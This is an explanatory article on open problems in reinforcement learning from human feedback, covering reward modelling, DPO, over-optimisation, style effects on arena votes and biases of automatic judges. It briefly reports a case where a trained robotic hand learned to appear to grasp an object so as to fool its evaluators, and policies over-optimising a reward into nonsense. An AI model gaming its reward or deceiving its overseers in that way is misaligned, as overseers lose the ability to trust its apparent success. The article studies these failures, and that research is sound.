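# Open questions in reinforcement learning from human feedback: style, over-optimisation, data and the limits of preferences

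## What is RLHF, and who has listed its unsolved problems?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model until the second model scores its answers highly. OpenAI credited the method when it announced ChatGPT in 2022, and Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia have used it on their own models.

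The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula. A programmer cannot define a clear explanation or a tactful reply in code. Many people could not write a good one themselves, but most readers can choose between two attempts. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the method's present form in 2017, when they trained agents to play Atari games from people's choices between short clips of play. Work on language models followed in 2019.

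### From base model to reward model

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text from the internet. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives the right name, then continues with text about internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a fully trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, answers in two sentences.

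The first step towards that behaviour is supervised fine-tuning. Developers train the base model to imitate example answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. RLHF then trains the model on whole answers, using judgements of which of two answers is better, so the model learns both which kind of answer to give and which kind to avoid.

Developers sample answers from the fine-tuned model and ask annotators to compare them. Each comparison yields a preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt with a label marking the one the annotator judged better. Annotators often also record how strongly they prefer it. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert describes an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for its early Claude models, ranging from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other. Most developers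 reduce such grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Meta kept the strength of the preference when it trained Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after the gains shrank.

The reward model learns from these pairs. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score r. To connect scores with verdicts, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the chance that one item beats another:

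P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

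If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the rejected answer 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger.

The formula uses only the gap between two scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The formula also ranks all answers on a single scale. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, whatever annotators do. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, and warns against treating it as a law of nature.

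### Training the policy

In the last stage the language model goes by the name of the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. One score covers the whole answer, and the answer has no influence on which prompt comes next, so the problem is much simpler than learning to play a game. The policy also starts from a capable model that developers do not want to wreck. They therefore maximise the reward minus a penalty:

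average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π₀ the starting model. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π / π₀) over answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and β controls the strength of the KL penalty. Casper, Davies and colleagues note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that in early experiments without the penalty, language models often learned to produce nonsensical text. Nonsense with a high score is an extreme case of over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the score after the answers have stopped improving.

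This objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes each answer's starting probability, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and divides by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose the starting model can give only two answers, A with probability 90% and B with probability 10%, and the reward model scores B higher by 2. The best policy gives B 15% of the time with β at 4, 45% with β at 1, and 86% with β at 0.5. The arithmetic is the same whether B is actually better or the reward model made a mistake, so the choice of β reflects how much the developer trusts the score. The starting model matters just as much, because an answer it would never write keeps a probability of zero however high its reward. Casper and colleagues point out that biases learned from web text can survive RLHF for this reason.

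With real answers nobody can compute Z(x), because it sums over every possible text. Reinforcement learning approaches the solution by sampling. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers proposed in 2023, avoids the sum by turning the solution round and solving it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Both answers in a preference pair belong to the same prompt, so they share the term with Z(x), and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. What is left contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. Putting it into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

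loss = −log σ( β log(π(chosen|x) / π₀(chosen|x)) − β log(π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x)) )

Developers can minimise this directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Each answer is scored by how much the policy has raised or lowered its probability from the starting point. With β at 0.1, a policy that has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one implies a 53% chance that the chosen answer wins. To imply 73%, it has to raise the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of about 22,000. This is a less drastic change than it sounds, because an answer's probability is a product over hundreds of tokens.

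One drawback of DPO is that its loss rewards only a wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Lambert describes how the probability of both often falls during training, with that of the rejected answer falling further. Other answers then become more likely, possibly including ones that appear nowhere in the data, and how much harm this does in practice is not well known. Plain DPO also learns from answers written by other models or earlier versions, so it gets no feedback on the policy's current answers. In several comparisons, it performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning. Lambert nonetheless considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data, and developers of leading models still use DPO because it is simple.

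### RLHF in the training pipelines of 2026

When ChatGPT appeared, RLHF was central to what developers did to a model after its initial training on web text. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT, established the usual approach. It used about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, about 100,000 comparisons for the reward model and another 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. In late 2024, Tülu 3 used about a million examples and a million preference pairs, followed by a short run of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics problems.

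That addition has since become the main focus in training reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1, whose training method other developers have copied, trained at length on checkable reasoning problems and used preference-based reward models only in the last stage, to refine the result. Lambert, writing in February 2026, sees most current innovation in checkable rewards and treats RLHF as one component among several. RLHF covers what a program cannot verify, chiefly style, tone and the small qualities that make an answer pleasant to use. Much of the feedback now comes from language models rather than people. A human judgement costs a dollar or more, while a model's costs less than a cent. Most popular open preference datasets now consist of model judgements, although the leading companies still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

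### What each stage measures in place of what people want

Developers want a model that people find useful, but they cannot measure usefulness directly, so each stage of the pipeline uses a substitute.

An annotator's label stands in for a preference, but it records only which answer won, not by how much. Training on comparisons therefore favours answers that are reliably acceptable over those that are sometimes excellent. In a small example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always values actions of type A at 1. The evaluator values actions of type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks them in the other 60% and values them at 0. B is worth 4 on average, four times as much as A. Yet A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to those verdicts would score A about 0.4 higher than B.

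The reward model's score then replaces the labels. This single number has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the influence of the annotator's culture and the labelling interface. The classic justification in economics for such a number is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 proof that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey a few axioms. One axiom is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert argues that RLHF meets essentially none of the conditions, because preferences change while people label, depend on how a question is framed, and can be circular when the choices are complex. The method's success shows that the score is still useful, but without those conditions no theorem guarantees that a higher score means a better answer.

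Casper and colleagues cite work showing that many different reward functions can fit the same feedback, even with unlimited data. So even if every label is correct, a reward model can match them all by relying on a feature that merely accompanies good answers in the training set.

Finally, benchmarks stand in for usefulness. Developers commonly test a reward model by counting how often it ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one in pairs it has not seen. Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because the goal is a good policy, and a reward model that ranks pairs more accurately can still produce a worse one. Developers can instead train a policy with the reward model and have people judge its answers, but this is expensive, and the result depends on many reinforcement learning settings. It also relies on human approval again, so whatever fooled the annotators during training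 is likely to fool them during evaluation.

### Two inventories of open problems

The survey by Casper and colleagues, a group of 32 researchers, sorts 23 problems by the stage at which they arise and marks each as tractable or fundamental. Better methods within RLHF could deal with a tractable problem. They may also ease a fundamental one, but overcoming it would take a method other than RLHF.

| Stage | Tractable problems | Fundamental problems |
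|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6, such as careless mistakes by annotators | 4, such as tasks too hard for people to judge |
| Reward model | 1, the cost of evaluating reward models | 4, such as one reward function for a diverse society |
| Policy | 4, such as loss of variety in the answers | 2, such as learning a wrong goal from correct rewards |
| Joint training of reward model and policy | 2, such as errors that build up as each shapes the other's data | none |

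Two cases from the survey show how it distinguishes tractable problems from fundamental ones. In the first, researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from evaluators who saw flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The survey calls this problem tractable because developers can show evaluators everything the policy observes. In the second, evaluators had unlimited time to find mistakes in a model's summaries and still missed more than half of the critical errors, even though they had all the information they needed. The survey calls this problem fundamental because human ability is limited and the tasks will get harder.

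Eight of the ten fundamental problems concern the feedback or the reward model, so better reinforcement learning algorithms would not address most of them. Casper and colleagues call their distinction between tractable and fundamental problems soft, and the reasons in their appendix do not always separate the two cleanly. They count careless mistakes as tractable while conceding that nobody can eliminate them, and they count reward models that generalise badly as fundamental even though better sampling "can and should" reduce the problem. Policies that attackers can exploit are also classed as tractable, though the appendix concedes that nobody has yet achieved certified protection against realistic attacks. Casper and colleagues describe the failure of one reward function to represent a whole society as a broader limitation of AI alignment itself, so abandoning RLHF would not solve it. "Tractable"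 is therefore best read as describing where a remedy would have to come from, with little indication of how soon one might be found.

The survey recommends dealing with the fundamental problems by avoiding RLHF or by compensating for it with other safety measures that do not fail in the same cases. It was written in 2023, before checkable rewards took over much of post-training, but these rewards replace human judgement only where a program can do the checking.

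Lambert, who has trained open models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, writes his list from the perspective of someone who buys and uses the data. His questions, grouped under four headings, are about what the labels contain rather than whether RLHF can be repaired in principle.

- **Collection context.** Most labels for the best-known models come from paid professionals. Do their choices carry over to the people who later use the model? Do annotators follow the instructions or their own values, and does labelling all day change what they prefer?
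- **Type of feedback.** Does a choice between two answers capture the preference that developers have in mind? Ratings on several criteria, marks on single passages and written critiques all carry more information, and all cost more to collect. Casper and colleagues list that trade-off among the fundamental problems.
- **Population.** Who does the labelling, how many people does it take to represent a given population, and is disagreement between them noise or information? OpenAI reported that roughly half of its InstructGPT annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were between 25 and 34.
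- **Expression in the model.** Do the preferences that developers asked for show up in the behaviour of the finished model?

The survey classed the selection of annotators as a tractable problem because developers could study and improve it. A 2026 textbook still lists it as an open question, which suggests that a lack of disclosure is more of an obstacle than a lack of techniques.

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. Developers translate such intentions into instructions for annotators, whose labels are then used to train the model. Outsiders can read the document and test the model's behaviour, but for the leading models they can see almost none of the steps in between, so Lambert describes the link from data to behaviour as largely unaudited. Casper and colleagues proposed that companies disclose, to the public or at least to auditors,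 how they choose and train evaluators, how they select examples, how consistently evaluators agree, and whether the reward model treats disagreement as noise.

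## How much does the style of an answer sway human votes?

Arena is a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, after which the site reveals their names. Companies advertise a high rank and journalists report it, so developers have good reason to train for whatever wins votes. If voters respond to bold text and bullet points as well as to content, some of a model's rank comes from its formatting. The paid annotators whose choices train reward models make the same kind of comparison and may well share the voters' tastes.

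### How style control works

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but gives the scores to models instead of to single answers. Each model has a strength β, and the chance that model A beats model B is σ(β_A − β_B). A logistic regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, added style features to this regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* gives the extended formula:

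P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …)

Each d is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, and each γ is a coefficient that measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The four features LMSYS included were length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The regression estimates all the βs and γs together. Arena then ranks the models by β, which now estimates how they would fare if their answers matched on all four features.

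An extra 20 tokens hardly change a long answer but can double a short one. LMSYS therefore divides each difference by the total for the two answers:

d = (feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

For answers of 500 and 520 tokens, this gives −20 / 1,020, or −0.02. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens, it gives −20 / 60, or −0.33. A final rescaling puts all the features on a common scale so their coefficients can be compared.

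In LMSYS's regression on votes from 2024, length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival therefore had 1.28 times the odds of winning, which turns an even chance into a 56% chance. The same difference in bold text changed an even chance by less than one percentage point. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 and that for bold text to 0.056. Long answers usually contain more formatting, so these coefficients then included part of the association between length and winning.

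Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, had shared sixth place with much larger models, but after the adjustment they fell to 11th and 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to tenth. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up from second to a tie for first.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, but Arena still uses the method. Arena's *FAQ* describes Bradley-Terry ratings with added features for style control, and LMArena has made the code public in *Arena-Rank*. LMArena also built a control for emotional tone because models had become more expressive. However, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the company returned to the plain formula for its Search leaderboard, because style affected votes there differently and it wanted to study how.

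The same technique can correct for other influences on votes. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to the regression for each preference. Removing the preference for the left-hand answer is uncontroversial, but length and formatting are harder cases because they may help the reader.

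### What 137,000 French votes show

The French government runs its own arena, Compar:IA, which opened to the public in October 2024 and works in much the same way. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed the votes released in July 2026. They dropped ties, kept one vote per conversation, and rebuilt each answer as it stood when the user voted. Their main analysis covers 137,113 votes on 116 models.

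Each result is the change in the odds of winning when an answer has one standard deviation more of some feature than its rival. The first set of estimates takes each formatting feature by itself, the second includes all five together, and the third adds length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. All the estimates control for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | By itself | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
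|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

The last column uses only the 127,092 votes for which every measurement was available. On those votes, the figure for bold in the middle column is 20.4%, so the fall to 11.0% comes from the added features, not the smaller sample. Bold text, headers, lists and length tend to occur together, and the regression divides their shared association with votes among them. The figures in the table therefore don't measure the effect of adding one feature to an answer while changing nothing else.

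These effects are easier to judge as win rates. If two models are evenly matched, each has 1 to 1 odds of winning a battle between them. If one then increases its use of bold text by one standard deviation, and the 19% figure applies, its odds become 1.19 to 1, and it wins 1.19 / 2.19 of the battles, or 54%. By convention, a rating gap of 400 points means tenfold odds, so the advantage is worth 400 × log₁₀(1.19), or about 30 points. This is a small edge in any one battle, but leading models are often that close. When LMArena fitted the plain formula to votes released in July 2025, 26 points separated third place from ninth.

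The association between vocabulary variety and votes was a surprise, since no arena had controlled for it. Variety is measured as the number of different words divided by the total number of words, averaged over a moving window of 50 tokens. The window keeps long answers from looking less varied just because longer texts repeat more words. The association remained when Zilinskas and colleagues left out capitalised words to roughly exclude names (+13.3%). They avoid calling the measure richness of vocabulary because an answer that goes into specifics also uses a wider range of words, so the measure may partly reflect content.

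Length counted for much more among short answers. An extra standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds among answers shorter than the median, but only 6.3% among longer ones. Arena's formula builds in a similar pattern because it measures length differences relative to the length of the answers. Zilinskas and colleagues used plain differences, which is one reason the French coefficients shouldn't be compared directly with those of 2024.

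Bold text also had a much weaker association with votes in longer conversations. In the full model, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds when the user had written one message and 3.1% when they had written several. The association for vocabulary variety barely changed (16.2% and 13.7%). Perhaps formatting matters less to voters once they have seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

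### Does the adjusted ranking measure ability better?

Small effects on single votes can add up to large changes in rank. In the French data, adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large 2512 from third to 24th, and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats its answers heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

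Compar:IA's live leaderboard applies style control by default, and the effect there was even larger. On 27 July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. GPT-5.3's rise gives some reason to think the control works, since few people would have expected it in 47th place, but other odd rankings remained. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked above the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro with or without the control, although Pro scores 155 to Flash's 140 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

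Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with benchmarks that do not use votes. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch index, the correlation between the raw ranking and the index was 0.72. It fell to 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and to 0.64 after adjusting for everything. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks they tried, which include tests of science, mathematics and programming. The full adjustment lowered it with six.

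These differences are small, and some comparisons rest on only ten models. The confidence interval for the change from formatting control reaches zero on every benchmark, so the results do not show that the adjustment does harm. The Epoch comparison also lacks GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, the two models that moved most on the live site. Still, if style control removed superficial effects and preserved differences in ability, one would expect the correlations to rise, and they did not. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side to show how much a model's position depends on presentation. A large gap between them shows that formatting affects the model's rank, but not which rank the model deserves.

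### Llama 4 and the dispute over private testing

Voters' taste in style becomes a practical problem when developers train models to suit it. In April 2025 Meta launched Llama 4 and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for its Maverick model, which put the model in second place. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that the score belonged to "an experimental chat version" that wrote long, relentlessly enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The version Meta released had a more ordinary tone and placed far down the leaderboard when Arena later ranked it.

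In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Arena blamed Meta for not making clear that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles for public review and promised to update its policies.

Without style control, the experimental version still came ninth in LMArena's fit of the votes released in July 2025. The released Maverick also did badly in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which ranks models by votes that users cast during ordinary chats. It came last of 13 models without style control and 12th with it. The contrast suggests that a developer can gain many places by training for voters' tastes, but it does not isolate the effect of style, since the two versions may also differ in what their answers say.

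A company can also tailor a model to voters by testing many versions and keeping the most popular. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million Arena battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that Arena had let a few companies privately test unreleased models and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

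Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. With 27 identical versions and a standard error of 5 points, the highest score would on average be about 10 points too high. If the versions really differ, the company also ends up with the one that best suits Arena's voters.

Singh and colleagues also criticised how Arena distributed data and how it retired models. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data from the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, shared 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style prompts. Arena officially listed 47 retired models, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that it had withdrawn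 without notice. They argued that such removals can make the remaining ratings unreliable. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had submitted its own models to Arena and thought the site showed them too rarely.

Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses some of these objections. Arena now keeps a public list of models it has retired from battles. A company that wants a model listed before release must confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. If the company tested the model anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version.

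Arena has kept its position on other points. It still lets every company test several variants in private, and it shares conversations from those tests with the company. In its FAQ, Arena defends private testing by saying that companies compare many variants internally anyway, and that testing on the site gives the public a say in which one they release. Arena also shows new and leading models more often, and argues that this does not bias the scores because the regression weights each battle to compensate.

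Fresh votes remove the luck from a score, but the variant being scored was still chosen because voters liked it best. The weights correct the scores but don't make access to the data more equal. The pressure to suit voters therefore remains, and whether this is harmful depends on whether what voters like is good for them.

### Is a preference for style a bias?

Lambert's *Beyond “Just Style”* responds to critics of early RLHF, who dismissed it as "just style transfer", a change in how a model presents what it already knows. Lambert agrees that RLHF changes style but disputes the word "just". He thinks style is bound up with the information itself, which is why a new retelling of familiar history can become a bestseller. Training that makes a model more enjoyable to use benefits users, whatever happens to its benchmark scores. People don't always prefer longer answers. Lambert attributes Llama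 3's high Arena rank to answers that were more succinct and clever than those of its contemporaries.

Lambert's main illustration compares how two versions of Tülu 3 70B, one before and one after training on preference pairs, answer the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The earlier version writes four paragraphs of plain prose, about 280 words. The later one writes about 500 words, starting with a definition and a contrast between RLHF and ordinary reinforcement learning, followed by five numbered points and lists of applications and challenges, all with bold labels. Lambert thinks the two answers contain similar information and that the training added structure, formatting and length.

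The second answer is easier to scan, but it also explains that people compare pairs of outputs and that the system infers a reward function from their choices, which is the central step of RLHF. The first answer only mentions "preferences between actions" in a list of possible kinds of feedback. Even an example meant to show a change of style also changes the content, and a voter could have preferred the second answer for either reason. Preference training as a whole also affects both style and content. According to Lambert, that stage of the Tülu 3 recipe also improved the model's mathematics, programming and ability to follow instructions.

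Lambert acknowledges that developers often made models too chatty. Alibaba reported in 2023 that DPO had improved its Qwen models' results in human preference evaluations but worsened them on benchmarks. Several research groups claimed that small models had beaten GPT-4 on automatic leaderboards, but these models scored well partly because they wrote longer answers, and they did not perform as well in actual use. When the Allen Institute for AI later trained Olmo 3, it released a version that was better at mathematics, programming and reasoning instead of the versions with the highest chat scores.

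Some evidence suggests that voters also respond to things with no value. Scale AI found that users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, even after it controlled for length and formatting. It suggests that people may take the delay as a sign of careful thought, which would be a clear case of bias, but also that slower answers may be better in ways the regression leaves out.

The same doubt applies to every style coefficient. Voters might like bold text for its own sake, or they might only want to find the main points, and answers with clear main points tend to have them in bold. Either preference could produce the same 19% figure. Style control corrects a mistake in the first case but penalises models for writing clearly in the second. More votes would make the 19% more precise but wouldn't show which preference produced it.

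Estimating a separate strength for each model helps only in part. It accounts for some models being better overall, but not for differences between one answer and the next, and a model may well write longer and more structured answers on subjects it knows well.

Each model's style is also so consistent that it is hard to separate the model from its style. In one test, *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced everything in each answer except the formatting marks with "xxx". A classifier still identified which chat model had written the answer 73.1% of the time. If a model formats almost all its answers, there are few plain ones to show how it would fare without the formatting.

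In the French data, Zilinskas and colleagues also found that models which use more formatting tend to have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. Formatting may win undeserved votes, or better models may organise their answers better. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on programming tasks and 6.1% lower odds on writing tasks, which suggests that voters want formatting where it is useful. However, this breakdown relies on a rough keyword classifier, and Zilinskas and colleagues treat it as exploratory.

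### Experiments that hold the content fixed

Researchers could isolate the effect of formatting by showing people the same content with and without it, assigning the versions at random, and counting the votes. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials on length and markdown. Arena's changelog mentions no such trials up to October 2026, and Zilinskas and colleagues still list this kind of experiment among the next steps for the field.

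*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) gives examples in which an answer's formatting changes but its content stays the same. GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A, then reversed its verdict when the researchers put parts of A in bold or turned them into a list. In one case, B was the more rigorous solution to a mathematics problem. These reversals look like a bias towards formatting, but the judge was a language model, and people may not make the same mistake.

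*Mind the Style* (2026) compared ratings from people who used a friendly chatbot with ratings from people who used a direct one. The friendly version scored slightly higher for naturalness (5.12 against 4.92) and helpfulness (6.16 against 5.98), but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment varied tone but not formatting, and each person rated only one chatbot. A style that barely affects such ratings could still affect which answer people choose when they see two side by side.

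Research on teaching materials offers some support for Lambert's view. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, on highlighting important material with headings, emphasis and similar cues. On average, people given these cues remembered more, applied what they had learned better and reported less mental effort. Formatting can therefore help people learn even when it adds no information, but these results don't show that it helps them choose the better of two answers.

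Zilinskas and colleagues predict from this research that, if readers use formatting as a guide, adding or removing it at random should change more votes after a single exchange than after a long conversation. They suggest recording how long people look at each answer, with their consent, to check whether formatting directs their attention. Randomly varying the formatting would show how much it alone sways voters. To learn whether it misleads them, researchers would also need to plant errors in some answers and see whether people miss more of them when the formatting is good.

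## Do automatic judges reward style more than people do?

Developers compare versions of a model far more often than they can run human evaluations. In between, they use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which popularised the practice, lists scale and fast iteration among the advantages of LLM judges.

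AlpacaEval is a typical benchmark with an automatic judge. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer a fixed set of 805 instructions. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, reads each instruction with the two answers in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate, so a model that matches the baseline gets 50%. The judge has no reference answer to check against, so its own preferences can strongly affect the result.

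### Length, formatting, order and self-preference

The 2023 paper named three biases. Position bias is a preference for the answer in a particular position, usually the first. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers even when they are less clear or less accurate. Self-enhancement bias is a preference for the judge's own answers, and later researchers also looked for favouritism towards models from the same family. A fourth bias is a preference for formatting. For example, GPT-4 reversed its verdicts after researchers added bold text or a list.

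These biases need different remedies. Randomising the order of the answers stops position bias from favouring either model over many comparisons, but it doesn't reduce the bias towards long answers. Self-preference is the hardest to measure, because the judge's own answers may actually be better.

One way to check whether models favour their own answers is to have several models judge the same answers, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) did in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. Mistral Large won 45.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo when it was the judge itself, 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was, and 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus was. However, Mistral Large also gave Claude 3 Opus a higher win rate than the other two judges did, and all three judges ranked the five models compared in the same order.

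### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's developers did not at first correct for length, because people in the data they analysed also preferred longer answers. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, model developers could exploit the judge's biases, probably more than they could have exploited those of human voters. Dubois and colleagues therefore asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

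They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For a tested model m, a baseline b and an instruction x:

P(m beats b) = σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ_m · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · h_x )

The θ terms are the overall strengths of the two models. ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ_m measures how much extra length helps the model being evaluated. Tanh flattens out, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and three as 0.995. The last term adjusts for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline. To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions over all 805 instructions.

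Suppose φ is 1, the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the other terms add up to −0.5. At equal length, the regression would predict a win with probability σ(−0.5), or 38%. The extra length raises this to σ(0.26), or 56%.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told the same models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. GPT-4 Turbo, competing against its own ordinary answers, won 22.9% of comparisons when concise and 64.3% when detailed. The correction narrowed this range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. For Claude 2.1, the range narrowed by only about 3 points, from 9.2–24.4% to 18.2–30.3%. Some of the remaining gap may be justified, since a very brief answer can leave out something useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's corrected win rate still varied between 23% and 29% as the requested length changed.

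Correcting for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Arena had no style control at the time, so its ranking still reflected any preference voters had about length. If the judge had favoured length only as much as voters did, the correction should have made the two rankings less alike. The increase therefore suggests that the judge favoured length more than voters did, although the evidence falls short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07).

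The regression also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected win rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2% and hardly affected entries that hadn't been manipulated.

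### Markdown against plain prose

Length control does not correct for formatting. The best direct test of formatting is a more recent paper, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), which compared five judges from four companies on 375 pairs of answers constructed for the purpose. Some pairs gave the same content once in markdown (the plain-text code for headers, lists and bold) and once as ordinary prose. Soumik presented these pairs in both orders. Other pairs matched a short answer with an expanded version that was on average 2.8 times as long and was meant to add no new facts.

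An unbiased judge should call all of these pairs ties. Soumik scored each judge by the share of its verdicts that favoured the markdown or longer answer minus the share that favoured the other, so +1 means the judge always chose the markdown or longer answer and 0 means it had no preference. The last column of the table covers 30 of the markdown pairs, which Soumik also gave to two people to judge.

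| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for longer answer | Chose markdown in the 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |
| Two people | | | 57% |

Four of the five judges chose markdown more often than the people did. Llama's figure understates the difference because Llama rated about seven of the 30 pairs as ties, which the people never did. In the rest, it chose markdown 22 times and prose once.

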